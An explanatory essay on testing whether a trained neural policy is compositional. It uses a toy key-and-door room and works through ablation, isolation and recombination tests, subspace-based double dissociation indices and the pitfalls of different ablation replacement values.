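# Testing whether a trained neural policy is compositional: ablation, isolation and recombination

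## What it would mean for a policy to be compositional

A neural policy is a network that maps an agent's observations, and sometimes an instruction, to actions. A robot arm's policy, for instance, takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs motor commands. A rollout is one run of a policy in its environment, from a starting state to the end of the episode. Researchers usually measure a policy by the share of rollouts in which it completes its task.

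Many tasks have stages that a person would name separately, such as reaching for a cup, grasping it and lifting it. Loosely, a policy is compositional if its skill divides into parts in some such way and the parts fit together in more than one arrangement. This definition combines three claims. The behavioural claim, which researchers call compositional generalisation, is that the policy succeeds on new combinations of skills it has learned, regardless of how it works internally. The structural claim is that the network contains separate parts that carry out separate subtasks, a property that Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) named structural compositionality in *Break It Down*. The third claim is that such parts are exchangeable, meaning that they still do their jobs when moved elsewhere, for instance into another policy.

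In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) study robot systems that chain separately trained skills. They start with an engineer who has retrained one skill and needs to know which existing chains still work, and how much testing it would take to find out. Neither a demonstration that the system handles new tasks nor a diagram of its modules would answer those questions.

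### The key and the door

Suppose an agent in a square room must fetch a key and then open a locked door. The key is in one of four places and the door is in one of four others, which makes sixteen layouts. The agent sees the whole room, its own position and whether it is carrying the key. Training covers twelve layouts and leaves out four, chosen so that every key position and every door position still appears in training.

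One policy for this room consists of two controllers. The first moves the agent to the key from wherever it stands and picks up the key. The second moves the agent to the door and opens it. A switch changes from the first controller to the second as soon as the agent holds the key. Qin and colleagues formalise the same arrangement for robot arms. They define a controller as a policy plus a rule for when its phase ends, and a composition as an ordered list of controllers.

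The other policy has memorised routes. It has one block of weights for each training layout, and each block stores the complete walk from the start to the key to the door. If the room matches a stored layout, that block controls the agent; otherwise the agent stands still.

Both policies open the door in all twelve layouts. They may step on the same squares, so someone who watches only training rollouts cannot tell them apart.

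To tell them apart, a tester has to interfere with a component, which can be a module, a set of neurons, a set of weights, or a subspace (a set of directions in a layer's activations that need not line up with single neurons). Ablation, or lesioning, removes or overwrites a component and measures what the policy loses, which shows whether the policy needs that component for a given subtask. An isolation test runs the component without the rest of the policy to find out whether it is enough for its own subtask. A recombination test puts components or skills together in a combination that nobody trained, to find out whether they still work. The tester can either give the intact policy a new pairing of familiar demands or move a component into another policy.

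If the fetching controller is removed, the agent never reaches the door with a key, so it would seem to have lost the ability to open the door too. To score door-opening separately, the tester uses a second starting state, in which the agent stands where the key was and already holds it. The table gives the expected results. All opening scores use this second starting state, except in rows about the whole task.

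| Test | Two controllers | Memorised routes |
|---|---|---|
| No interference, training layouts | Completes 12 of 12 | Completes 12 of 12 |
| Ablation of one component | Without the fetching controller: fetches in 0 of 12, opens in 12 of 12 | Without one route: fetches in 11 of 12, opens in 11 of 12 |
| Isolation of one component | Fetching controller alone: fetches in 12 of 12, opens in 0 of 12 | One route alone: fetches in 1 of 12, opens in 1 of 12 |
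| Recombination of skills: the four unseen layouts | Completes 4 of 4 | Completes 0 of 4 |
| Recombination of components: a transplant into an agent that must fetch a key and open a chest | Works, if the chest controller can start from where the fetching controller stops | Nothing matches, and the agent stands still |

The memorised policy has separable parts, but each handles a layout rather than a subtask, so removing one makes the agent fail both subtasks in that layout. Lepori and colleagues measure this contrast with two differences. For each component, they subtract accuracy on the other subtask from accuracy on the target subtask, first for the component alone and then for the network without it. If the subtasks have separate parts, the first difference should be positive and the second negative. For the fetching controller, the differences are 12 − 0 = +12 in isolation and 0 − 12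 = −12 after ablation; for a stored route, both are zero. Their networks were image and text classifiers, trained, for example, to spot the odd one out among four pictures by whether one shape lay inside another and touched it.

Both tests are needed because either can mislead on its own. Ablating the layers that process the image of the room would abolish fetching, but it would also abolish opening, and those layers are far from sufficient for fetching. Conversely, if the network contained a spare copy of the fetching controller, ablating one copy would not impair fetching, although either copy would pass the isolation test.

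The results also depend on how the tester divides the policy into components. Suppose a tester could split the blocks of the memorised policy, putting the first half of every route into one component and the second half into another. On the twelve training layouts, ablation and isolation would then give exactly the two-controller pattern. The tester could detect the memorisation only by using an unfamiliar layout or starting the policy from a square off the stored routes. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) make the corresponding point about language in *Compositionality decomposed*. The usual principle is that the meaning of a whole is a function of its parts and how they combine. They argue that this principle is formally empty without a theory of the parts, because a system that treats every sentence as a single part also satisfies it. A tester of policies likewise has to state the subtasks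 and the candidate components beforehand.

### Where the tests come from

Recombination was used earlier in genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by crossing the codes of good candidates. According to the building-block hypothesis, crossing works because short, useful fragments of code pass from parent to child and accumulate. Ablation comes from the study of brain injury. Neurologists inferred what a region does from what patients could no longer do after losing it, and they put most trust in a double dissociation, where two injuries produce opposite patterns of loss. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, adopted ablation. Unlike neurologists, they can also run the removed piece alone. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, freeze a trained network and learn a mask, an on/off choice for each weight, that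 keeps only the weights a subtask needs. They use the mask for the isolation test and invert it for the ablation.

The idea that recombination reveals something about inner structure comes from philosophy. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) contrasts neural networks with classical models of the mind, whose representations are built by combining parts, as sentences are. The argument rests on systematicity, the observation that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by saying that both thoughts contain the same constituents. An agent in the key-and-door room would be systematic in this sense if learning to handle the north key with the west door, and the south key with the east door, also made it able to handle the north key with the east door.

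Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, while most of the benchmarks that cite them measure behaviour. Success on new combinations is evidence of structured representations only if nothing else could have produced it. Failure is also ambiguous, because the representations may lack structure, or something downstream may fail to use the structure they have. Recombining skills therefore tests behavioural systematicity, and evidence about representational systematicity has to come from inspecting the network's internals or intervening on them. Structural compositionality is similar to representational systematicity, but it also requires the parts to be separable.

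Even the behavioural claim needs its own measurement. Hupkes and colleagues trained three kinds of network to carry out nested string-editing commands, such as reversing or appending, and designed the task so that high accuracy should require recombining known operations. The Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, scored 0.92 on ordinary test items but 0.72 on items containing pairs of operations that never occurred together in training. The accuracy of the other two networks fell further, from 0.79 to 0.53 and from 0.85 to 0.56.

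### Generalisation without separate parts

A third policy for the key-and-door room walks over every square, row by row, and on each one presses a single "use" button that picks up a key or unlocks a door. When it reaches the end, it starts again, and it opens the door within two sweeps in all sixteen layouts. It has no separate parts for fetching the key and opening the door, and any damage to the sweep harms both subtasks.

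The closest thing to this in trained networks comes from communication games. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) had one network describe an object with several attributes in a short message and another network reconstruct the object from it. When the training data was varied enough, the pairs handled unseen combinations of attributes almost perfectly. The researchers then scored how compositional the messages were, and the scores correlated significantly with success on unseen combinations in only 4 of 141 settings. One score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far each position in the message carries information about only one attribute. In the setting they examined most closely, pairs with over 98% accuracy on unseen combinations had scores ranging from 0.02 to 0.72.

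These scores describe the code that passes between two networks and provide little evidence about parts inside either network. They do show that networks can recombine successfully using a code that does not appear compositional. Codes that appeared compositional but generalised poorly were rarer, at least for the position score. Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on it, 90% reached the 80% accuracy threshold for generalising well.

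Generalisation can also be an artefact of which combinations the tester holds out. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that Transformers which answered directly, without intermediate steps, scored 70–100% on new combinations of functions in some settings and near zero in others, even with only two functions to combine. Much of the difference came from equivalences between training and test items. If one of the functions leaves its input unchanged, for instance, a "new" combination may compute the same thing as an old one. Similarly, if the stored route to the east door in the key-and-door room also works for the south-east door, the memorised policy can solve a held-out layout without composing anything.

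Even so, there is evidence that behaviour and structure often go together. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) finds that ordinary networks generalise to new combinations as data and model size grow, provided that training covers the space of tasks well enough. When they succeed, a simple linear readout can recover the constituents of the task from the activations. However, a readout shows only that information is present. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick erased a concept, such as the layout of shapes, from the representations of five image networks. Their detector for that concept then mostly failed, while their detectors for other concepts mostly kept working, as they should if the concepts are separate parts. But classifiers that named whole pictures from the same representations still got the layout right far more often than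 chance. Lovering and Pavlick leave open whether the classifiers relied on some other trace of the layout or the erasure was incomplete. A readout is therefore weaker evidence for structure than an ablation that changes what the network does.

### Separate parts without generalisation

Suppose we put a gate in front of the two controllers that lets them act only in layouts that occurred in training. Ablation and isolation give the same results as before on those layouts, but the agent does nothing on the four unseen ones. Lepori and colleagues give a less contrived example. A probabilistic model with intact, distinct variables for shape and colour may still misclassify a blue circle as red if it has learned that blue things are very rare.

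Trained networks can resemble the gatekeeper. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, who trained a Transformer on problems generated from a few hidden variables. The experimenters could decode the variables from its activations, but the Transformer failed to use them on unfamiliar combinations. It succeeded on those combinations once the experimenters added a second network that took the decoded variables as explicit input.

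A different explanation is that the parts exist only for combinations that occurred in training. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* to explain an apparent conflict between their results and earlier ones. They could replace the internal encodings of many networks with an explicit formula that pairs each item with its role, such as "doctor" with "subject", and the networks' behaviour changed little. Yet earlier studies have repeatedly found that networks make errors on known words in new roles. McCoy and colleagues illustrate their explanation with an early word-embedding model, a table with one vector per word, whose vectors fit the sum king − man + woman ≈ queen. If the training text had never contained "queen", training would not have moved that word's vector to the position that fits the sum, despite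 the regularity among the other words. This is a thought experiment, and whether it explains the failures of larger networks is an open question.

So a failed recombination test does not refute a claim about structure. Structure can still greatly help a network generalise. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), a network with separate blocks learned a function of two inputs and extended it to regions where it had no training data, while a fully connected network and one with a narrow middle layer showed sizable errors there. Each block had learned one of the task's component functions. This was a highly favourable case, since the task was small and had a known decomposition that matched the blocks.

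### Parts that work only at home

Suppose the fetching controller always finishes with the agent facing north, and the door controller has come to rely on that. The policy opens every door in all sixteen layouts, and ablation separates it cleanly into two parts. But if the door controller is paired with another agent's fetching controller, which finishes facing east, the agent sets off toward the door in the wrong direction. The failure is in the interface, meaning the activations or world states that one component passes to the next. Qin and colleagues write the success rate of a chain as ρ(c₁, …, c_K), so the effect of exchanging component i is ρ(c₁, …, c′ᵢ, …, c_K) − ρ(c₁, …, cᵢ, …, c_K). This effect depends on the other components in the chain, so the same component can raise the success rate of one chain and make another fail.

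A network can fail to reuse its own parts. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to do two additions, a + b and c + d, each modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. One adder would have been enough for both. In a recurrent network, which processes its input in steps and so could have used one adder twice, the weights selected for the first sum scored 100% on that sum and 1% (chance) on the second. With those weights removed, the network scored 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second. These results clearly show two adders, each attached to its own inputs and outputs. In these experiments, sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were.

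Compositional codes may transfer more easily to new networks. In the communication games, Chaabouni and colleagues found that new networks learned the more compositional codes more easily, even when their architecture differed from that of the original pair. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) disputes that this holds in general, reporting that non-compositional codes could be learned just as quickly, or more quickly, depending on the task. Learning a code is also easier than a transplant, because the new network can adapt.

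A successful exchange proves little about the policy that the component came from. The fetching controller behind the gatekeeper would work in another agent, even in the layouts where its own policy stands still. If somebody installs the whole row-by-row sweeper as the chest agent's fetching component, it will eventually pick up the key and the chest controller will take over. The transplant will count as a success, although the sweeper never contained a separate part for fetching keys.

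## Choosing the components to test

Even within a single layer, the test's result can depend on which components are chosen. Suppose a layer of two neurons carries a signal *a* for fetching the key and a signal *b* for opening the door. The first neuron's activity is *a* + *b* and the second's is *a* − *b*, so with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 the activities are 4 and 2. Later layers recover *a* as half the sum and *b* as half the difference. If the tester sets the first neuron's activity to zero, the activities become 0 and 2, and later layers compute *a* as 1 and *b* as −1. Zeroing the second neuron also corrupts both signals. The tester would conclude that the layer mixes the two subtasks.

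Ablating directions instead of neurons gives the opposite answer. Removing the direction in which both neurons rise together leaves their activities at 1 and −1. Later layers then read *a* as 0 and *b* as 1, so the ablation has removed the key signal and left the door signal intact.

### Modules drawn in the architecture

The easiest components to test are the modules shown in the architecture diagram. The designer fixed their boundaries before training, so the tester can delete or exchange a module without searching for it, and the boundaries could not have been chosen to fit the test result. However, training does not guarantee that each module learns a distinct function.

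*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) studies when neural modules specialise. In one of its datasets, an agent receives the size, shape and colour of one of eight objects, along with the object's index number. It must output three left or right turns, which depend only on the features, and a memorised behaviour unique to that object. The network can compute the turns from the features or look them up by index. Both solutions fit the training data, but they need different amounts of it. Three suitably different objects are enough to determine the mapping from features to turns, and a random draw of three is sufficient 57% of the time (91% for a draw of four). The full mapping, including the memorised behaviours, requires all eight.

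Jarvis and colleagues used linear networks, whose training they could solve exactly. An undivided network never learned the purely feature-based solution on any dataset in the family they studied, although it could have represented it. Divided networks learned it only when the division perfectly separated the feature-based part of the task from the rest. A convolutional network that labelled handwritten numbers from 0 to 999 behaved as the theory predicted. So a component whose boundary is drawn slightly wrong may well contain a mixture of functions. Jarvis and colleagues also describe the interface problem in earlier modular systems, whose modules worked consistently only alongside the partners they had trained with.

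How separate do the boxes have to be? Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two recurrent modules of 100 neurons and showed each module one handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each module could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other a single bit, odd or even. The experimenters varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. They measured structural modularity with a standard score, *Q*, which compares the connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. For this network it works out as

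Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p),

which runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to 0.5, when the modules are disconnected.

They then measured in three ways how far each module specialised in its own digit. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only above *Q* = 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections were in place. On the third, it stayed low until about *Q* = 0.4. At *Q* = 0.35, where roughly 18% of the possible connections were in place and a wiring diagram would still show two obvious blocks, the modules specialised little or not at all.

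In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) repeated the experiment with 25 neurons per module and an ablation-based measure. Specialisation was again weak even above 0.4. It was stronger when the modules were small, had few connections between them and received separate inputs, and it disappeared when one digit strongly predicted the other. In densely connected networks, it also dropped within a trial as soon as the modules exchanged information.

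When each module in that study had its own output, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied context. This is arguably a division of labour, but the measures were designed to detect one digit per module, so they scored it as low specialisation. A negative result can therefore mean that the tester has the right components but the wrong list of functions.

Training can encourage modules to take on roles. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that concentrating the weights inside module boundaries reduced accuracy without giving the modules meaningful roles. Making groups of neurons compete for inputs worked better, in that each group's activity came to correlate with particular classes of input. This correlation does not show that the network needs the group for those classes.

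### Neurons and clusters of neurons

If the architecture has no separate modules, groups of neurons with similar activity are a more promising choice than single neurons. A tester can silence a single neuron directly, without any fitting, but the test can go wrong in the way the two-neuron layer shows. Removing one neuron from a large network may also have too little effect to detect.

*Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (Yang, Joglekar and colleagues, 2019) describes single recurrent networks trained to perform 20 tasks. In the Anti task, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1 it must report the stronger of two stimuli. A separate input specifies which task to do. These networks resemble instructed policies, except that their responses do not affect what they observe next.

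For each neuron and each pair of tasks A and B, Yang and colleagues compared how much the neuron's activity varied across trials:

FTV = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B).

A neuron with a variance of 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B scores 0.8, and a neuron with equal variance in both tasks scores 0. Neurons with similar profiles formed clusters. Silencing one cluster lowered performance only on the tasks that involved a particular computation.

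The clusters depended on the network's activation function, which converts each neuron's total input into its activity. They appeared with softplus, whose output is always positive, but not with tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues concluded that methods that analyze the whole population's activity together might suit the tanh networks better. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained both kinds of network on 11 such tasks and found the same contrast. For Anti and DM1, 74% of the neurons in the softplus networks had a score beyond ±0.5, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

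Clusters have two other weaknesses. Variance shows when a neuron is active, but the network may not use that activity, so a lesion has to confirm the cluster's role. A cluster also may not correspond to a single function. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* describes lesioning clusters and running them alone, and found that a cluster's contribution to the same task could differ considerably between input modalities.

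Learned masks select individual weights, so they can divide one neuron's connections between two components instead of assigning the whole neuron to one. But the search for a mask can succeed too easily. Béna and Goodman warn that masks can pick out high-performing networks even among random weights.

### Phases of behaviour

A tester can also divide the behaviour into phases and treat each phase as a candidate component, as with Qin and colleagues' controllers for robot arms. Phases are useful because the tester can define and score them before examining the network's internals. However, the network may not switch to different internal components when the phase changes.

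Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied this in networks trained on 15 tasks adapted from those of Yang and colleagues. In a memory task, the network receives a cue identifying the task, receives a stimulus, holds the stimulus's direction in memory, and then responds. Driscoll and colleagues analysed each of these periods separately, searching for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay constant if the network's input does not change. Memory of a direction, for example, relied on a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. They call a recurring arrangement of fixed points, together with the activity around it, a dynamical motif.

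A network trained on a single memory task used the same ring in the memory and response periods, which an observer would see as separate phases. When the go signal arrived, the ring rotated into a position where it could affect the output. Networks trained on many tasks also used the same ring across several of them. Motifs were shared even in networks almost ten times larger and trained without noise, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing.

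Driscoll and colleagues then clustered the neurons by how much their activity varied in each period and silenced one or two clusters at a time. One lesion impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, activity stayed close to normal during the stimulus period, but the network failed later, when the ring no longer rotated towards the output. A tester who scored only whole tasks would have seen the failure but not which step had failed. Another lesion impaired tasks that required a response opposite the stimulus but barely changed activity in the matching tasks that required a response towards it.

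They also tested whether the network could use old motifs in a new task. They trained networks on two tasks, one with opposite responses and one with memory. They then froze everything except the input that signals a new task requiring both. The networks learned the new task about as quickly as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Without earlier training on opposite responses, learning was much slower or failed. This is good evidence that the motifs are reusable, although the network needed some training to connect them. Yang and colleagues had combined existing task inputs without any training.

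The cluster boundaries are less certain than the lesions might suggest. Driscoll and colleagues used an arbitrary clustering cutoff and joined neighbouring clusters for two of the six lesions. To test whether two tasks shared a motif, they gradually blended one task's input into the other's and tracked the fixed points. A smooth change indicates a shared motif, but a break does not prove that the motifs differ, because the fixed points might change smoothly along another path between the inputs.

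Their result for tanh networks was important for what followed. The same task periods grouped together as in the softplus networks, so the organisation seemed to be present, but it did not line up with individual neurons. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that this is because motifs that might interfere with each other need to occupy perpendicular directions. In their account, when activity can only be positive and training penalises high activity, the perpendicular directions with the smallest penalty are those of individual neurons. This does not apply to tanh networks, where activity can also be negative.

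### Subspaces

A subspace can pick out the *a* direction in the two-neuron layer, which no choice of neurons can do. Subspaces and clusters of neurons can both describe the same network. In recordings from two areas of cortex, *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* found operations that reused shared subspaces, and also neurons whose response profiles were more clustered than random mixing would produce. The drawback of using subspaces is that the experimenter has to find the right one among infinitely many.

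Saha and colleagues find it by training a transformation. At a given moment, the activities of a layer's *D* neurons form a list of numbers, *h*. They multiply *h* by a *D* × *D* matrix *Q* (unrelated to the modularity score of the same name) and cut the result into three blocks:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res].

The first block should contain what task A needs and the second what task B needs. The residual block keeps everything else. How much freedom *Q* has depends on which of three families it comes from:

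- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a group of neurons.
- An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the activity, keeping all lengths and angles. A rotation by 45 degrees would separate *a* and *b* in the two-neuron layer.
- An invertible matrix can also stretch and shear. This is necessary when the signals lie along directions that are not perpendicular, since no rotation can then put each in its own block. Saha and colleagues limit the condition number, the ratio between the strongest and the weakest stretch.

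Each family includes the one before it. The most restricted family that achieves a separation therefore indicates how the network arranges its computations.

To train *Q*, Saha and colleagues attach a linear readout to each task's block and minimise

L = L_task(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L_task(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λ · L_reg,

where *f* is a readout, *y* is the correct output and the last term keeps *Q* within its family. This objective asks only that each block be sufficient for its own task. It contains no reward for sparing the other task when the block is gone, so the ablation that follows is a real test.

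For the ablation, they run the full network on 500 held-out trials per task. At every time step they apply *Q*, set one block to zero, convert the result back into neural activity with the inverse of *Q*, and let the network continue. They then compare its accuracy on both tasks with the intact network's.

### The double dissociation index

If an ablation harms task A and spares task B, task A may just be harder, so that any damage would show up there first. A second ablation with the opposite effect makes this explanation much less plausible, which is why a double dissociation carries more weight than a single one. Saha and colleagues turn it into a number:

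DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 ).

The selective drop, Δˢᵉˡ, is the accuracy lost on the task an ablation targets, and the collateral drop, Δᶜᵒˡ, is the accuracy lost on the other task. The index is the smaller of the two selective drops minus the larger of the two collateral drops, or zero if the result is negative. In the key-and-door room, the two controllers score 1 − 0 = 1, while two stored routes score 1/12 − 1/12 = 0.

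Some of their other networks allow a more realistic calculation. These networks received inputs that in effect represented moving coloured dots, and a cue indicated whether to report the motion or the colour. Accuracy on both tasks started at 0.872. Removing the motion block reduced motion accuracy to 0.508 and colour accuracy to 0.836. Removing the colour block reduced colour accuracy to 0.558 and motion accuracy to 0.846. The selective drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

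Each report was a choice between two options, so a network reduced to guessing would still be right half the time, and its accuracy would fall by only 0.372. The index of 0.278 is about three quarters of that drop, so it is less modest than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. Indices from tasks with different chance levels are therefore not directly comparable, which is a reason to report the four drops alongside the index.

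### What the index showed

For Anti and DM1, two tasks with no computation in common, the results were as follows.

| Components | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, chosen by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces from an orthogonal *Q* | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces from an invertible *Q* | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Training a permutation to find better groups of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. So although the tanh networks looked unstructured neuron by neuron, they contained subspaces that the experimenters could remove with fairly selective effects. This supports what Driscoll and colleagues had inferred from patterns of variance, and adds the ablation that their tanh result lacked. It also revises the conclusion drawn from Yang and colleagues' clusters. Their lesions identified real parts in softplus networks, but finding no clusters in tanh networks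 was not evidence that those networks lacked parts.

In the motion-and-colour networks, even rotations failed, with scores near zero for every block size from 2 to 50 dimensions. Only invertible matrices produced a separation. How well a direction predicted a signal was again a poor guide to whether the network used it. Saha and colleagues found one direction that predicted the motion signal well (R² = 0.77) and another that predicted colour (0.76), but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

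Saha and colleagues extend the argument to image and language models. In one image model, the block trained to capture artistic style retrieved pictures in the same style 16 times as well as the content block did when *Q* was invertible, but only 1.1 times as well when *Q* was a permutation. The ResNet image models were an exception, with weak style retrieval throughout. Retrieval, like a readout, is weaker evidence than ablation, and Saha and colleagues propose behavioural tests as the next step.

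### Could a flexible *Q* create the separation?

An invertible *Q* can reproduce any split that a rotation or a permutation can, and more, so it could find a separation in almost any network. Held-out trials partly address this, since a *Q* that had only fitted the noise in its training trials would do badly on new ones. But they don't correct for choosing the best of many versions of *Q*. During training, Saha and colleagues kept the version that scored highest on an approximation to the index. Their scores of 0.70 and 0.47 for an invertible *Q* also match the maximum that their appendix gives across all the block sizes and condition-number limits they tried. A tester who fixed the settings beforehand should expect somewhat lower scores.

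The most convincing control uses tasks that share computation. DlyDM1 is DM1 with a delay between the two stimuli, so it requires the same comparison plus memory. CtxDM1 requires the same comparison, but the network must also ignore a second set of stimuli. Saha and colleagues picked the best setting for these pairs too. The highest index for DM1 and DlyDM1 was 0.052 in the softplus networks and 0.000 in the tanh networks. For DM1 and CtxDM1 it was 0.048 and 0.002, so picking the best setting cannot, by itself, produce an index near 0.47.

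These pairs also help answer a subtler objection. Each task has its own input signal, so removing a block that captured only Anti's signal might disable Anti even if Anti and DM1 shared all their other machinery. But DM1 and CtxDM1 also have separate signals, so that pair should have scored high too if separate signals were enough.

Two further controls come from ten motion-and-colour networks, where the trained *Q* scored 0.261 on average. Saha and colleagues replaced each trained *Q* with 100 random matrices that stretched the activity by the same amounts but in random directions, and the average fell to 0.0009. This control is fairly easy to pass, since a small block in a random direction will mostly miss both computations. Retraining *Q* on shuffled answers is more demanding, because it removes only the true tasks and leaves the search as free as before. The score was then 0.010. In an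 image model, shuffled labels likewise reduced the separation of content and style to about chance. The method also failed, as it should, to separate a picture's exact content from its category, which the content determines.

Saha and colleagues do not report the random-matrix or shuffled-answer controls for the networks trained on 11 tasks, which supply the main result. They also report no control with untrained networks. Driscoll and colleagues did compare trained with untrained networks, and found that task periods were grouped much more consistently among the trained ones, so they could attribute the grouping to learning rather than to the inputs or the design. An equivalent control for *Q* would have to keep the recurrent weights random and train only the output, since a network that cannot do the tasks has no accuracy to lose. When Béna and Goodman retrained a full readout on random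 recurrent weights, the network still recognised digits extremely well, because so much of the input remained in its activity. A trained *Q* might also separate Anti from DM1 in such a network, in which case the separation would depend more on how the tasks present their stimuli than on anything the network had learned.

### When two tasks share a part

The near-zero scores for overlapping tasks are reassuring about *Q*, but they do not justify Saha and colleagues' description of these pairs as nonmodular. A network might perform DM1 with a comparison part and DlyDM1 with the same comparison part plus a memory part. If removing the comparison part lowers performance by 0.8 on both tasks, and removing the memory part lowers it by 0.8 on DlyDM1 only, then the weaker selective drop and the worse collateral drop are both 0.8, and the index is 0. Yet the network consists of two clean parts and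 reuses one of them, which is what one would hope to find in a compositional policy.

The residual block may hold some of the shared machinery. In the motion-and-colour networks, removing it reduced both accuracies from 0.872 to about 0.72. It is better to name subtasks rather than whole tasks, and to write down in advance which tasks should get worse when each part is removed. Driscoll and colleagues' lesion of the delayed-response cluster fits this approach, because the prediction covers every task, whether or not it has a delayed response. If an agent fetches keys for both doors and chests, removing the fetching controller should impair both tasks, unless the agent starts with the key in hand.

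## Removing components and measuring what is lost

To ablate a component, a tester replaces its output with another value, runs the damaged policy through full rollouts, and compares its score on each subtask with the intact policy's. Choices at each step can change the result.

### What to put in the component's place

When a component is removed, later layers still require a value in place of its output. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many rollouts, and resample ablation uses its output from another rollout.

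Setting a neuron to zero does not always remove its signal. Suppose the key is always in either the north or the south of the room. One neuron's activity is 6 when the key is in the north and 2 when it is in the south, and later layers steer by how far the activity is above or below 4. Setting this neuron to zero sends a stronger "south" signal than the neuron ever produces. The ablated agent walks south in every layout and still fetches the southern keys, so the tester wrongly concludes that the neuron is needed only for northern keys. Setting the neuron to its mean of 4 would have removed the signal.

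Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They take two inputs that differ only in the signal of interest. If the component's activity is *a* on the current input and *a′* on its partner, with midpoint *m*, then a replacement value *v* amounts to a dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. For a northern key, *a* is 6 and *a′* is 2, so zero ablation gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(2 − 6) = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. For a southern key, the dose is +2, which doubles the correct signal. Resampling gives a dose of −1 or +1, depending on which rollout the value comes from, so about half the time it changes nothing.

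Replacing a component's output with zeros can also disturb the rest of the network. Many networks contain a normalisation step that divides a layer's activity by its overall size. If an ablation makes the activity smaller, this step amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for one attention head, a unit that moves information between words. On the words where the head mattered most, amplification occurred in 91% of cases when its output was replaced with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the score of the correct next word, although the head had been supporting that word.

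Mean ablation is usually gentler, but the mean may be a value that never occurs, like the 4 in the example. Resampling avoids this problem but makes the results noisy, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 other prompts. With policies, the replacement also has to come from a comparable moment, since a value from the first step of one rollout is a poor replacement for a value from the doorway in another. If two kinds of replacement give different results, those results probably depend more on the replacements than on the component.

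### Running and scoring the rollouts

The intact and ablated policies should start from the same states. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), for example, takes a robot system made of separate software modules, removes one group of them at a time, and tests each version on the same 100 episodes. Removing the modules that adjust the robot's base lowered the success rate from 47% to 35%. Removing any one of the other groups lowered it to between 39% and 41%.

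If the two sets of 100 episodes had been independent, the standard error of each difference would have been about 7 percentage points, and a drop from 47% to 41% could easily have been chance. With matched episodes, the tester can count how many outcomes changed. If six successes became failures and no failures became successes, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result only about 3% of the time. If 20 successes became failures and 14 failures became successes, the same 6-point drop would be weak evidence of an effect.

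The tester can start some rollouts with the key already in the agent's hand, so that opening is scored separately. The tester can also ablate a component for only part of a rollout. If the fetching controller only fetches, removing it after the agent has picked up the key should make no difference.

### How a small fault can look like a lost skill

Unlike a classifier's outputs, a policy's actions determine its next input. If removing a component changes one action, the policy can reach a state that never occurred in training, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too and even the intact components may fail.

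Suppose a task takes 60 actions and fails if any of them is wrong, and an ablation makes the policy choose wrongly 2% of the time. The chance of success is then 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. A tester who saw success fall from 100% to 30% might report that the policy had lost a skill, although it still chooses correctly 98% of the time, which is the score a classifier with the same fault would get.

Mistakes in real tasks are rarely this damaging, but some tasks come close. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them back, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In the key-and-door room, a step in the wrong direction adds only a couple of moves.

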